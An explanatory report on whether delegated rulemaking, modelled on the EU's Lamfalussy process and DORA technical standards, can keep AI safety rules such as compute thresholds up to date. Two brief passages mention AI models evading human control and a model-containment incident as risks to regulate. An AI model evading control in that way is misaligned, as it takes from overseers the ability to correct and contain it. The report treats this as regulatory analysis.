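# Can secondary rulemaking keep AI safety requirements current as capabilities change quickly?

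## What secondary rulemaking is and what it must keep up with

In secondary rulemaking, a government department, agency or other executive body writes binding rules under a power that a legislature has given it. The legislature sets the main duties in a law, and the executive body fills in the technical detail and revises it when circumstances change, without needing a new law each time. Del Monte and Mańko (2021), writing for the European Parliament's research service, observed that executives make law in the EU, its member states and other Western democracies, and that in many countries such rules have the same legal force as parliamentary legislation. Much of the law on food additives and bank capital is made this way. AI safety is a newer candidate because the abilities of AI models change within months, while a legislature often needs years to amend a statute. The hope is that a regulator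 with delegated power can keep the requirements current.

In the EU, "primary law" means mainly the treaties, according to EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law*, so the EU's AI Act is "secondary law". Elsewhere, primary legislation commonly means any law that a legislature passes, which would include the AI Act, and a secondary rule is a binding rule that an executive body makes under such a law. This second usage is more helpful for comparing countries.

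### One requirement in four pieces

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows how a single safety requirement can be split into parts. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT) must assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. The Act itself sets this duty, so only the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, can change it.

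The trigger for a duty like this is in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. This kind of limit is called a compute threshold. The legislature set the number in primary legislation, but in the same article it directed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend it through secondary rules when necessary, for example because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

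The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date, standardised tools, but does not specify which tests to run, how many attempts a model gets or what counts as a worrying score. It also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but leaves the contents of the reporting form to lower-level rules.

These pieces go out of date at very different rates. A duty to assess risk will probably still make sense in ten years, and a reporting form might last several years. The threshold and the tests become outdated soonest, and most of the argument about delegation concerns them.

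The threshold is also not absolute. A developer above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both routes work case by case, so they can reduce the effects of a bad threshold but don't fix it. Developers still plan around the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting it and that, according to the Act's preamble, they should know beforehand that they will, because computing power for large training runs has to be booked in advance.

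### Binding rules, and documents that resemble them

One of the EU's two main kinds of secondary rule is the delegated act, which lets the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The Commission would need one to change the 10²⁵ threshold. *Use of delegated acts in European legislation*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, lists the conditions. The parent law must set the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, which usually lasts five years. The act must be general and cannot target a specific situation. The Commission consults experts from all member states, then Parliament and the Council have two months to review the act, and either can block it by objecting.

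An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law, such as a common form, under the control of a committee of national representatives. If a draft fails in committee, the Commission can submit a revised version within two months or take the draft to an appeal committee within one month, according to the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*. Del Monte and Mańko warn that the line between implementing and delegated acts is less clear than it first appears.

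In the United States, an agency usually makes a binding rule by notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons, which a court can review. In the United Kingdom, ministers make statutory instruments under powers in an Act of Parliament. Parliament can reject an instrument but, with rare exceptions, cannot amend it.

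Guidance and codes of practice also shape conduct, but they don't bind anyone in the way these rules do. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law. The Commission issued guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025. They cover, among other things, how a developer can contest its classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines did not and could not change the threshold. A code of practice is a document that companies may sign to show how they meet a legal duty.

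Harmonised standards come closest to law. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirement (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*). If no adequate standard appears, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. Differences in legal force matter for any claim that a legal system is flexible, because a regulator may be able to rewrite its guidance in weeks and still have no power to change the duty that the guidance interprets.

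### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the pacing problem. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) traces the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who in 2011 described regulators facing wave after wave of technical change. It uses the AI Act as an example. The Commission's April 2021 proposal dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. The legislature was still working on the Act when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

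It is debatable whether law should change quickly, though. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, weigh the pacing problem against the older idea that people must be able to predict what the law will require of them. They also cite Sweden's Contracts Act of 1915, which has not needed constant revision and still governs agreements in commercial conditions its drafters could not have foreseen. Courts can apply words like "reasonable" to new facts, but they can't reinterpret a number such as 10²⁵. General wording is therefore an alternative to constant revision for the duty to assess risk, but much less so for a threshold or a test.

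Regulators also risk acting too early. A premature rule can entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting leaves people unprotected in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, calls this the evidence dilemma.

Scores on one reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, illustrate how fast AI capabilities can change. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in "ARC-AGI-3" that humans could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The same model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A regulator who had written this test into a rule in the spring as a marker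 of unusual ability would have needed a new test by winter, and would also have needed to specify the setup.

A single test can mislead, so broader measures matter more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, a little more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a related index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before, with the break in April 2024. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. This is a problem for regulators, who have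 to notice a change before they can respond to it. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on simulated data, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions. It also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the runs with no acceleration.

### What a late update costs

How outdated a compute threshold is can be roughly estimated from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training computation. Better algorithms let a later model match an earlier one with less computation.

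Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress by modelling a capability score as *k* × log(compute) + *b*. The slope *k* measures how much the score rises with compute, and *b* represents algorithm quality. They estimated *k* from families of models that share one training recipe, and its average was 0.168. Among the leading models, they found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

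If a legislature sets a threshold at *C* operations because a worrying capability takes that many to reach, the same capability will take *C*/6ᵗ operations after *t* years. The table shows this for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It also shows how the error changes if the number of operations needed falls threefold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), or ninefold, the rate Ho and colleagues found when they looked only at the most efficient models of each period.

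| Time since the threshold was right | Compute for the same capability, at 6× a year | Error at 3× a year | Error at 6× a year | Error at 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 18 months | 6.8 × 10²³ | 5.2 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²² | 27 | 216 | 729 |

Update delay is the time between the change that makes a rule out of date and the day a revised rule applies. The error in a threshold grows exponentially with this delay. If a regulator needs eighteen months to turn its evidence into a rule in force, then at sixfold growth a year the new threshold is already wrong by a factor of 15 on its first day. If the regulator then leaves it unchanged for three years, the error reaches a factor of over 3,000. Cutting the procedure from eighteen months to six would divide every later error by six.

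The regulator could set the number for the day the rule will apply. That is sensible, but the forecast is poor. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the yearly factor, so the right correction for an eighteen-month procedure could be anywhere from a factor of 1, which is no change, to a factor of about 350.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some are shaky. It assumes that the threshold was right when the legislature set it and that the rate is steady, though the recent record shows an acceleration. The slope comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models. Two imply a four- or fivefold yearly gain, and the third implies a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues say they regard with more suspicion. They also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence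 explosion?*, explains that it may not, because many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. If so, the bottom row of the table is probably exaggerated, because methods that save compute at 10²⁵ operations may save much less at 10²². On the other hand, the estimate leaves out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs and can need little compute for what they do.

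The figure of 216 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. But even with a threefold change each year, a threshold is off by a factor of 27 after three years, and no plausible reading of the evidence makes it safe to leave a threshold unrevised for that long.

### Too low and too high at once

A single compute threshold cannot both single out the leading models and catch every model above a fixed level of danger. To catch every such model, a legislature has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To single out the leading models, it has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Training runs are growing because developers are spending more and each unit of money buys more computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware for a given price at about 1.3 times a year. More and more developers can therefore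 cross a fixed threshold with models that are far behind the best of their time.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then after three years a model trained with 5 × 10²² operations can do what once required 10²⁵. The 10²⁵ threshold would not cover it, because its training compute is 200 times too low. A middling commercial model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would face the full set of duties, even though the leading models by then may use many times more.

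People in the United States are already making both complaints, each about a different threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, and that the costs would burden smaller developers. He had warned in October, in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that such a law would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

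Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued the opposite about the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that McCandlish concluded a rule based on that figure alone can miss capable models, and that the company has favoured 10²⁵ since June. At sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would offset about fifteen months of progress, after which the threshold would need to be lowered again.

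The disclosure weakens Sacks's figure, at least as a description of the whole frontier, but it doesn't refute the point about small firms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as very bad news for most of the proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to lie above 10²⁶. If they do, models near the frontier fall on both sides of the California threshold.

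A regulator may eventually need to replace the measure, not only change the threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, examined another candidate, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before its later training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three OpenAI models with almost the same loss scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index because their later training differed, so a limit on loss would have treated all three alike. The EU legislature partly allowed for this problem by empowering the European Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators as well as move the threshold. The Commission has said that it could add further thresholds alongside the present one.

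How well a regulator uses such a power can be judged on speed, expertise, capture and accountability. Speed means the whole delay from the first sign of change to the day the new rule applies. Expertise determines whether the new number is better than the old one, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the frontier companies hold much of it. A regulator that depends on those companies for knowledge is open to capture, where rules come to serve the industry's interest instead of the public interest the law was meant to serve. Even supporters of delegation acknowledge that it reduces accountability. Emborg, who wanted the Commission to have wide powers over the AI Act, conceded that the Commission could then act without the active approval of Parliament and Council, and relied on their right to object or to take the power back.

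## How the Lamfalussy process divides financial rulemaking

For about twenty-five years the EU has made much of its financial law in layers, through the Lamfalussy process. It is named after Alexandre Lamfalussy, a central banker who chaired the seven-member Committee of Wise Men, which EU finance ministers asked in July 2000 to study the regulation of securities markets. *Final Report of the Committee of Wise Men* (Lamfalussy, Herkströter and colleagues, 2001), published on 15 February 2001, described a nearly unanimous view that EU rules were too slow and too rigid for markets that were changing ever faster because of electronic trading, globalisation and the new euro.

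### Why the old method was slow

Securities law went through co-decision, in which the European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text that the Commission proposes. According to Lamfalussy and colleagues, this took over two years on average across all subjects, and longer in finance. Their initial report of November 2000 gave an average of three years for a regulation or directive, even without political trouble. Most of these laws were directives, which every member state must write into its own law, and this step took at least another eighteen months. On those figures, a new rule took about four and a half years to reach the firms it governed.

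Some proposals took far longer. A directive on company takeovers was still not law after twelve years, and a statute for European companies had been under discussion for more than thirty. The EU's rules on prospectuses, the documents companies publish when offering securities to investors, were over twenty years old.

The committee's complaint about rigidity is the more relevant one for AI. Directives mixed lasting principles with day-to-day rules, so even a small technical change, such as updating a form, needed a new Commission proposal and the full co-decision procedure.

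The committee's own evidence shows that delay also had causes other than detail. Its initial report mentioned laws outside finance that the EU had adopted in under eight months when the political will existed. In its final report, the committee put much of the blame on the Council, where governments complicated simple proposals by trying to fit fifteen sets of national law into one text. A takeover law that stalls for twelve years has probably stalled over a political disagreement, which moving the technical parts to a lower level would not settle.

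The EU also had a 2005 deadline for its Financial Services Action Plan, a set of 42 measures adopted in 1999. Lamfalussy said in *Opening comments to the Press* that there was no chance of delivering the plan on time without profound reform.

### Separating principles from detail

Lamfalussy and colleagues saw a trade-off between how much technical detail a law contains and how quickly it can be adapted. They thought that splitting rules into framework law and faster implementing measures would remove the trade-off "at least in part". Parliament and Council would agree sooner if they debated only the essentials, and they could leave later updates of the detail to others. The split would also bring national regulators' knowledge into EU rules. Several member states and the United States already regulated securities this way.

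It is hard to decide which provisions are principles and which are details. The European Court of Justice had held that the basic law must contain the "essential elements", but the committee acknowledged that nobody had ever defined "essential". It proposed no general test and left Parliament and Council to decide, law by law, what to delegate and how far the executive could later change it.

In one of the committee's examples, prospectuses, the framework law would define a public offer, give the authorities their powers and settle which languages a company could use. Lower-level rules would list what a prospectus must contain for each type of security. The committee also redrafted a 1982 directive on companies' half-yearly reports to show what a framework law might look like. The new version required companies to publish reports "on a regular basis" and "within a fixed time limit", but no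 longer specified the limit. The AI Act, by contrast, specifies its compute threshold in the law itself.

### The four levels

Level 1 is the framework law, which Parliament and Council adopt by the ordinary procedure. The committee wanted regulations instead of directives wherever possible, because a regulation applies directly in every member state, without the eighteen months of national lawmaking that a directive requires.

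Level 2 sets the detailed rules. In the 2001 design, the Commission would ask a committee of national securities regulators for technical advice and set a timetable. The regulators would consult the markets, vote by qualified majority and send their advice, with any minority opinions made public. The Commission would then write a proposal and submit it to a second committee, made up of senior representatives of the member states, which had up to three months to vote. If that committee approved, the Commission could adopt the measure. If it voted against or gave no opinion, the proposal went to the Council, which had at most another three months.

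Level 3 is cooperation among the national supervisors who apply the rules. Lamfalussy and colleagues counted about forty public bodies dealing with securities markets in the EU, with different powers and responsibilities, so countries could interpret the same text differently. The regulators' committee would agree common guidelines and review its members' practices. Its decisions at this level required consensus and were not binding, but they were expected to carry considerable authority.

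At Level 4 the Commission enforces the law, if necessary by taking a member state to court. The committee wanted the Commission to be bolder, but found very few of its staff working on breaches of financial law. Firms were often reluctant to complain because they feared losing business.

The update mechanism is therefore at Level 2. Level 3 affects how consistently a revised rule is interpreted and Level 4 affects compliance with it, but neither can change a binding number.

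### From advisers to drafters

The regulators' committee began work in 2001 as the Committee of European Securities Regulators, and banking and insurance later got their own committees. On 1 January 2011 three EU agencies, known together as the European supervisory authorities, replaced these committees: the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

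The old committees advised the Commission, which could use their advice as it liked when it wrote its proposal. Market supervisors now usually draft the legal text themselves, through the new agencies, and the Commission has the final say. ESMA's founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010), forbids the Commission to change the content of an ESMA draft without first coordinating with the agency. If ESMA misses a deadline, the Commission can set a new one. The Commission can write the standard itself only if ESMA misses the new deadline too, and it must still give the agency six weeks to propose amendments.

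The agencies also have a stronger role at Level 3. National authorities and firms must "make every effort" to follow ESMA's guidelines. Each national authority has two months to state whether it will comply and, if it won't, why not.

The 2001 design relied on a single treaty article about powers to implement rules. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, there have been two, and Level 2 now consists mainly of delegated acts under Article 290 and implementing acts under Article 291. A regulatory technical standard is a delegated act that a supervisory authority drafts and the Commission adopts. An implementing technical standard, such as a reporting template, follows a similar route under Article 291. The Commission also writes some Level 2 acts itself, with advice from the authorities.

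The new treaty moved political control of regulatory technical standards to a later stage. The member states' committee no longer votes on the text before the Commission adopts it. Instead, either the European Parliament or the Council can stop a standard by objecting after adoption. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such standards at any time, although standards already in force remain in force. Unless revoked, the power renews automatically every four years.

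Both kinds of standard must be technical and must not imply "strategic decisions or policy choices". The preamble to a related directive (Council of the EU, 2010) reserves policy decisions for Parliament, Council and Commission under their usual procedures. A compute threshold would be hard to reconcile with this restriction, because whoever sets the number also decides which developers bear the cost. A reporting form for AI incidents would fit more easily.

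### One standard from mandate to application

Banks increasingly rely on outside companies for computing, and those companies often subcontract part of the work. A bank may therefore not know who runs the servers for its payment system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), is the Level 1 law on such risks. Its Article 30(5), which Springlex (2022) reproduces, required the three supervisory authorities to draft a standard by 17 July 2024 specifying what a financial firm must assess when a supplier subcontracts services that support critical or important functions.

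The table compares the legal time limit for each step with what happened to this standard.

| Step | Time limit in law | Subcontracting standard |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council give the mandate | None | 14 December 2022 |
| Authorities consult the public | "Reasonable time" | 8 December 2023 to 4 March 2024 |
| Authorities submit the draft | 17 July 2024, set by DORA | 17 July 2024 |
| Commission adopts the draft or sends it back | 3 months | Sent back on 21 January 2025 |
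| Authorities respond | 6 weeks | Opinion of 7 March 2025 |
| Commission adopts the final text | None after a response | 24 March 2025 |
| Parliament or Council may object | 3 months, or 6 if either asks | No objection |
| Publication in the Official Journal | None | 2 July 2025 |
| Entry into force | Date stated in the standard | 22 July 2025 |

The consultation lasted a little over twelve weeks. It opened with the European Supervisory Authorities' *JC 2023 67 CP on draft RTS subcontracting* (2023), which included a draft of the cost-benefit analysis that the law normally requires. The authorities must also seek advice from standing stakeholder groups, and EBA (2024) published such advice on this draft. In urgent cases, an authority can skip both the consultation and the cost-benefit analysis if they would be highly disproportionate.

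The authorities say they submitted the draft on 17 July 2024, the deadline, but it may have been slightly later. DLA Piper's *Second batch of technical standards under DORA* (2024) notes that the subcontracting standard was missing from the batch published that day, and Mondaq's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA* (2025) dates the final report to 26 July.

The Commission then had three months and took just over six. Missing the deadline has few legal consequences. The Commission must inform Parliament and Council if it cannot adopt a standard in time, but the draft does not take effect by default and nobody else can adopt it.

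The Commission rejected the draft in a letter, objecting to Article 5, on the chain of subcontractors (Mondaq, *European Commission rejects draft DORA RTS on sub-contracting*, 2025). According to the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the Commission thought that the article's provisions on monitoring this chain went beyond what DORA had empowered the authorities to specify, and wanted the article removed. The authorities agreed that the change would bring the draft into line with their mandate, and proposed no further amendments. They also reminded firms of related duties elsewhere in DORA and its rules.

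Level 1 is supposed to limit Level 2 in this way. This matters for AI because a regulator who notices a new risk cannot cover it with a technical standard unless the legislature's wording allows it. A narrow mandate protects the legislature's choices, but some updates then need a new law.

The authorities' boards approved their opinion on 3 March, a day before the six-week deadline, and published it on 7 March. ESMA's *The ESAs acknowledge the European Commission's amendments to the technical standard* (2025) urged the Commission to finish without further delay. The Commission adopted the standard on 24 March.

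The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), requires a firm to decide, before signing a contract, whether the supplier may subcontract such services. The firm must check that the supplier can identify all its subcontractors. The supplier must announce material changes early enough for the firm to assess them, and the firm can end the contract if the supplier makes them despite an objection.

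The Parliament and the Council had three months to object, a month longer than usual for delegated acts. Counted from adoption, that period ended on 24 June, and the standard appeared in the Official Journal eight days later. It entered into force on 22 July (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA*, 2025). Because it is a regulation, member states did not have to turn it into national law.

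The standard can take effect before the three-month objection period ends if both institutions tell the Commission that they don't intend to object. An earlier version of the rule, reproduced by Better Regulation, set an initial objection period of only one month when the Commission adopted an authority's draft unchanged. A 2019 amendment removed that shorter period, so the three months now apply to unchanged drafts too.

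If the Commission uses its three months and accepts the draft, and neither institution objects or waives the waiting period, a finished draft needs six months plus the time for publication. A disagreement with the authority adds six weeks and an extended objection period adds three months, for a total of ten and a half months, not counting the steps that have no time limit. The subcontracting standard took a year and five days from submission. These figures exclude drafting and consultation, which for that standard took up most of the nineteen months between the mandate and the submission.

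Even the six-month route is slow for a compute threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report*, a threshold that was right when the authority submitted it would be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 when it took effect. At the sixfold yearly gain given in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it would be wrong by a factor of about 2.4. Six months probably matters much less for the rules on subcontracting.

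The procedure may change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending ESMA's founding law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists "refining Level 2 empowerments" among its ways to simplify the rules. A legislative alert from BILL shows amendments to the procedure for regulatory technical standards. The Council of the EU (2026) reported that EU leaders wanted agreement on the package by the end of 2026. In July, Roux (2026) reported in *EU govts committed to market integration deal by October, with refocused talks* that finance ministers were aiming for October. Changing how the EU makes Level 2 rules requires Level 1 legislation, so the proposal has to go through the full legislative procedure.

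### The safeguards of 2001

Lamfalussy and colleagues knew that making rules faster could make them worse or less legitimate. Their initial report drew forty-one replies, mostly from the private sector. All welcomed its general direction, but the respondents insisted that speed should not reduce quality.

Consultation was the first protection. On complex subjects, the regulators would publish a paper on the problem and the options, take comments for up to three months, then publish a draft and take comments for up to three more. They had to consult over the internet and attach a summary of the comments to their final advice. Most of this survives in ESMA's founding law, which also requires the agency to explain how it used the comments. But two full rounds of comments would take six months before the regulators sent the Commission anything.

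The committee also wanted a group of outsiders to monitor the process. Parliament, the Council and the Commission would each nominate two members. The group would report every six months on where the bottlenecks were and who was responsible, but would not propose remedies. A full review would follow in 2004, or sooner if the process was plainly failing. If the review found no prospect of success, the committee thought the EU might have to change its treaty and perhaps create a single financial regulator.

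Parliament's role was the most contested part of the design. Its members feared that the four levels would weaken their right to decide laws jointly with the Council. The committee answered that Parliament would help to set the scope of every delegation, receive all the drafts and have a month to check that the final draft stayed within that scope. If Parliament resolved that it did not, the Commission would have to re-examine the measure and take the "utmost account" of Parliament's position, but could still adopt the measure.

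Some had asked for a "call-back" that would let Parliament and the Council oppose a measure within a set period. The committee was interested but concluded that the treaty of the time did not provide for it. It relied partly on the Commission's self-interest instead, since Parliament could be less willing to delegate again if the Commission ignored it. Article 290 later gave both institutions the right to object.

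## The case for delegating technical detail to regulators

The Lamfalussy committee wanted to take detail out of EU framework laws because securities markets were changing faster than Parliament and Council could legislate. Supporters of delegation in AI make much the same argument about models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) sets out an early version of this argument for the most capable models. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

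They thought self-regulation by companies was a useful first step but probably not enough, and that safety standards could in time become legal requirements. They also worried about acting too soon, so they made it a priority that requirements be "regularly updated via technically-informed processes".

Under one option that Anderljung and colleagues describe, the law would cover models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control. An expert regulator would list these capabilities and revise the list as technology and society changed. The legislature could name the factors that the regulator must consider, to keep the list from growing without limit. Anderljung and colleagues worried that the list might be too rigid for the pace of AI, or that regulators might keep widening it until it overburdened developers.

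### The argument in four premises

The case for delegation comes down to four claims:

1. Technical requirements go out of date faster than a legislature can reopen a law.
2. An agency can revise one number without reopening the political bargain around it.
3. Specialists make fewer errors of detail than legislators do.
4. Binding rules apply to firms that would not volunteer.

The claim about speed has good support for compute thresholds, since the compute needed for a given capability falls perhaps sixfold a year. Other parts of a law can become outdated even sooner. Six members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, on 23 July. A month later, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add wording on containing models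 because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bill in committee is easy to change, but if Congress had already passed this one, Subramanyam would have needed a second act to add the wording.

Agencies can act faster than Congress but may still be too slow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which discusses a US agency that would certify AI models, predicts that agencies' "sluggish" rulemaking will fall behind improvements in algorithmic efficiency. It proposes frequent review of the rules and a power to restructure the certification process as AI advances.

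Delegation can also keep technical updates from reopening political disputes. A statute on AI often settles several disputes at once. The FRONTIER Act would place new federal duties on developers and stop states from adding their own on the same subjects. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the state laws the bill is aimed at. Many groups dislike such trades. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026). If only Congress could change the compute threshold, any proposal to change it would give both sides an opening to fight over state laws again. An official who changes the threshold by rule has no power over the rest of the bargain, so the change need not reopen that fight.

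The claim about specialists is plausible but harder to support. Legislators have to cover every subject, while an agency can hire people who work on one, and it may see information that companies don't publish. Anderljung and colleagues expected that a regulator with oversight of model development could adapt its rules more quickly for this reason. But *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where experts' detailed rules disappointed. US nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. The specific requirements they imposed on power plants did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and critics also found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. AI regulators don't start out knowing more than the industry, as the nuclear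 regulators did.

ARI and its allies wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for a law that empowers the government, rather than the companies, to set safety standards. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary commitments, but a weaker one for having an agency write the rules, because a statute in which the legislature chose every number would bind a reluctant firm just as well.

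The claims about speed and the bargain favour moving detail out of statutes, but not necessarily to an agency, because a company can revise its own safety policy faster than any agency can revise a rule. The case for an agency therefore holds only if the requirement changes too often for a legislature and matters too much to leave to the companies.

### Who should specify a requirement

Not every requirement meets both conditions. Schuett and colleagues offer a way to sort them. They distinguish three levels at which someone can fill in the detail of a requirement: legislation, regulation (which here means secondary rules) and voluntary standards. They then ask four questions about the bodies at each level:

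- How much expertise and information does each body have, compared with the others, and how much could it acquire?
- How often does the requirement need updating, and how onerous is the process?
- Do the body's incentives match the purpose of the rule?
- Can the body above oversee the one below, or take the task back?

Policymakers may prefer a standards body if the regulator cares only about avoiding accidents and ignores the harm to innovation. But more of the work should stay with the regulator if industry dominates the standards body and mainly wants lower compliance costs.

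Schuett and colleagues say that legislation usually takes longest to update, but that voluntary standards can also be slow, especially when many parties must reach consensus. Whether regulators or the bodies below them are quicker "varies by jurisdiction". This supports taking fast-changing detail out of statutes, but it doesn't establish that a regulator should always set it.

Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices on a UK government list, including model evaluation. The same questions can also help with compute thresholds and bans on particular uses, which are not on that list.

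A regulator is well placed to set a compute threshold. To do so, it must know how much compute recent models used and what those models can do. Companies hold much of this information, but a regulator can require them to report it, and Schuett and colleagues think regulators can write quite specific reporting requirements. The threshold needs frequent revision. Developers just above it have an interest in raising it, which is a reason not to let an industry-led body set it. A legislature can also oversee the regulator's choice fairly easily, because it can see at once that the number has changed.

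Evaluation methods are much harder to delegate. Schuett and colleagues wanted evaluation requirements to stay abstract for now at all three levels, including voluntary standards. Their main reason is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show what it can do. The best techniques can differ from model to model, and a developer's own staff usually know which ones work on theirs. A regulator who prescribed a detailed test could easily choose one that misses a dangerous ability. Schuett and colleagues would have the regulator judge whether a developer's method is adequate rather than write it, which still delegates to the regulator, but delegates judgment more than rulemaking.

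In a related approach, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed private verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would submit its benchmarks and methods and a plan for keeping them up to date. It could lose the licence if technology made its methods obsolete. The verifier would thus be responsible for staying current, although an official would still have to recognise that a method had become obsolete.

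The answers to the four questions favour the legislature when the decision is whether to ban a use, as the AI Act does with certain kinds of social scoring. That decision depends less on how a model works than on what people should be allowed to do to one another with it. A better model seldom makes an unacceptable use acceptable, so the ban needs few updates, though a regulator may still have to explain which new systems it covers. The four questions cover competence, motivation and openness to oversight, but not who has the right to decide, which may matter most for a ban.

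This sorting depends on what was known in 2024. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with broad principles under close supervision, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards specific rules as best practice emerged. They assumed, among other things, that many safety practices were immature and that regulators were better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They acknowledged that anyone who rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

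### How much power to delegate

According to the AI Act's preamble, the Act delegates powers to the Commission to ensure that the framework "can be adapted where necessary" (*Recital 173*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The recital's list of what the Commission may change includes the compute threshold, the benchmarks and the rules on several kinds of technical documentation, but not the Act's banned uses.

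The Commission may also amend the list of high-risk AI systems, which goes beyond technical detail. One use under discussion for that list was assessing whether a person is likely to reoffend. Whether such a tool should carry heavy legal duties is partly a question about policing. While the Commission prepares a change, Parliament and the Council must receive all the documents at the same time as the member states' experts, and may send their own experts to the Commission's expert meetings.

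According to Emborg's essay for Verfassungsblog, the Commission had asked for power to amend only the individual uses on the high-risk list, within fixed areas such as law enforcement. In May 2023 Parliament proposed giving it more power than it had requested, by letting it add, remove and amend whole areas as well. The final Act kept the areas fixed.

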